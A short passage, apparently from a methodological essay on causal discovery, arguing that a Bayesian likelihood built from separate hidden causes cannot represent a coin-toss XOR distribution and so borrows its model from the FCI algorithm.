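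One could instead write a likelihood with a separate hidden cause for each of the four associated pairs, which makes both independences hold automatically. But this covers only part of the model. Suppose A and B are independent tosses of a fair coin, D is a copy of A, and C records whether A and B differ. A is independent of B, and C is independent of D, but no set of such hidden causes can produce this distribution. Someone who already accepts FCI's conclusion might not mind leaving such cases out, but would then be taking the model, and with it the likelihood, from the method that the Bayesian calculation was supposed to explain.
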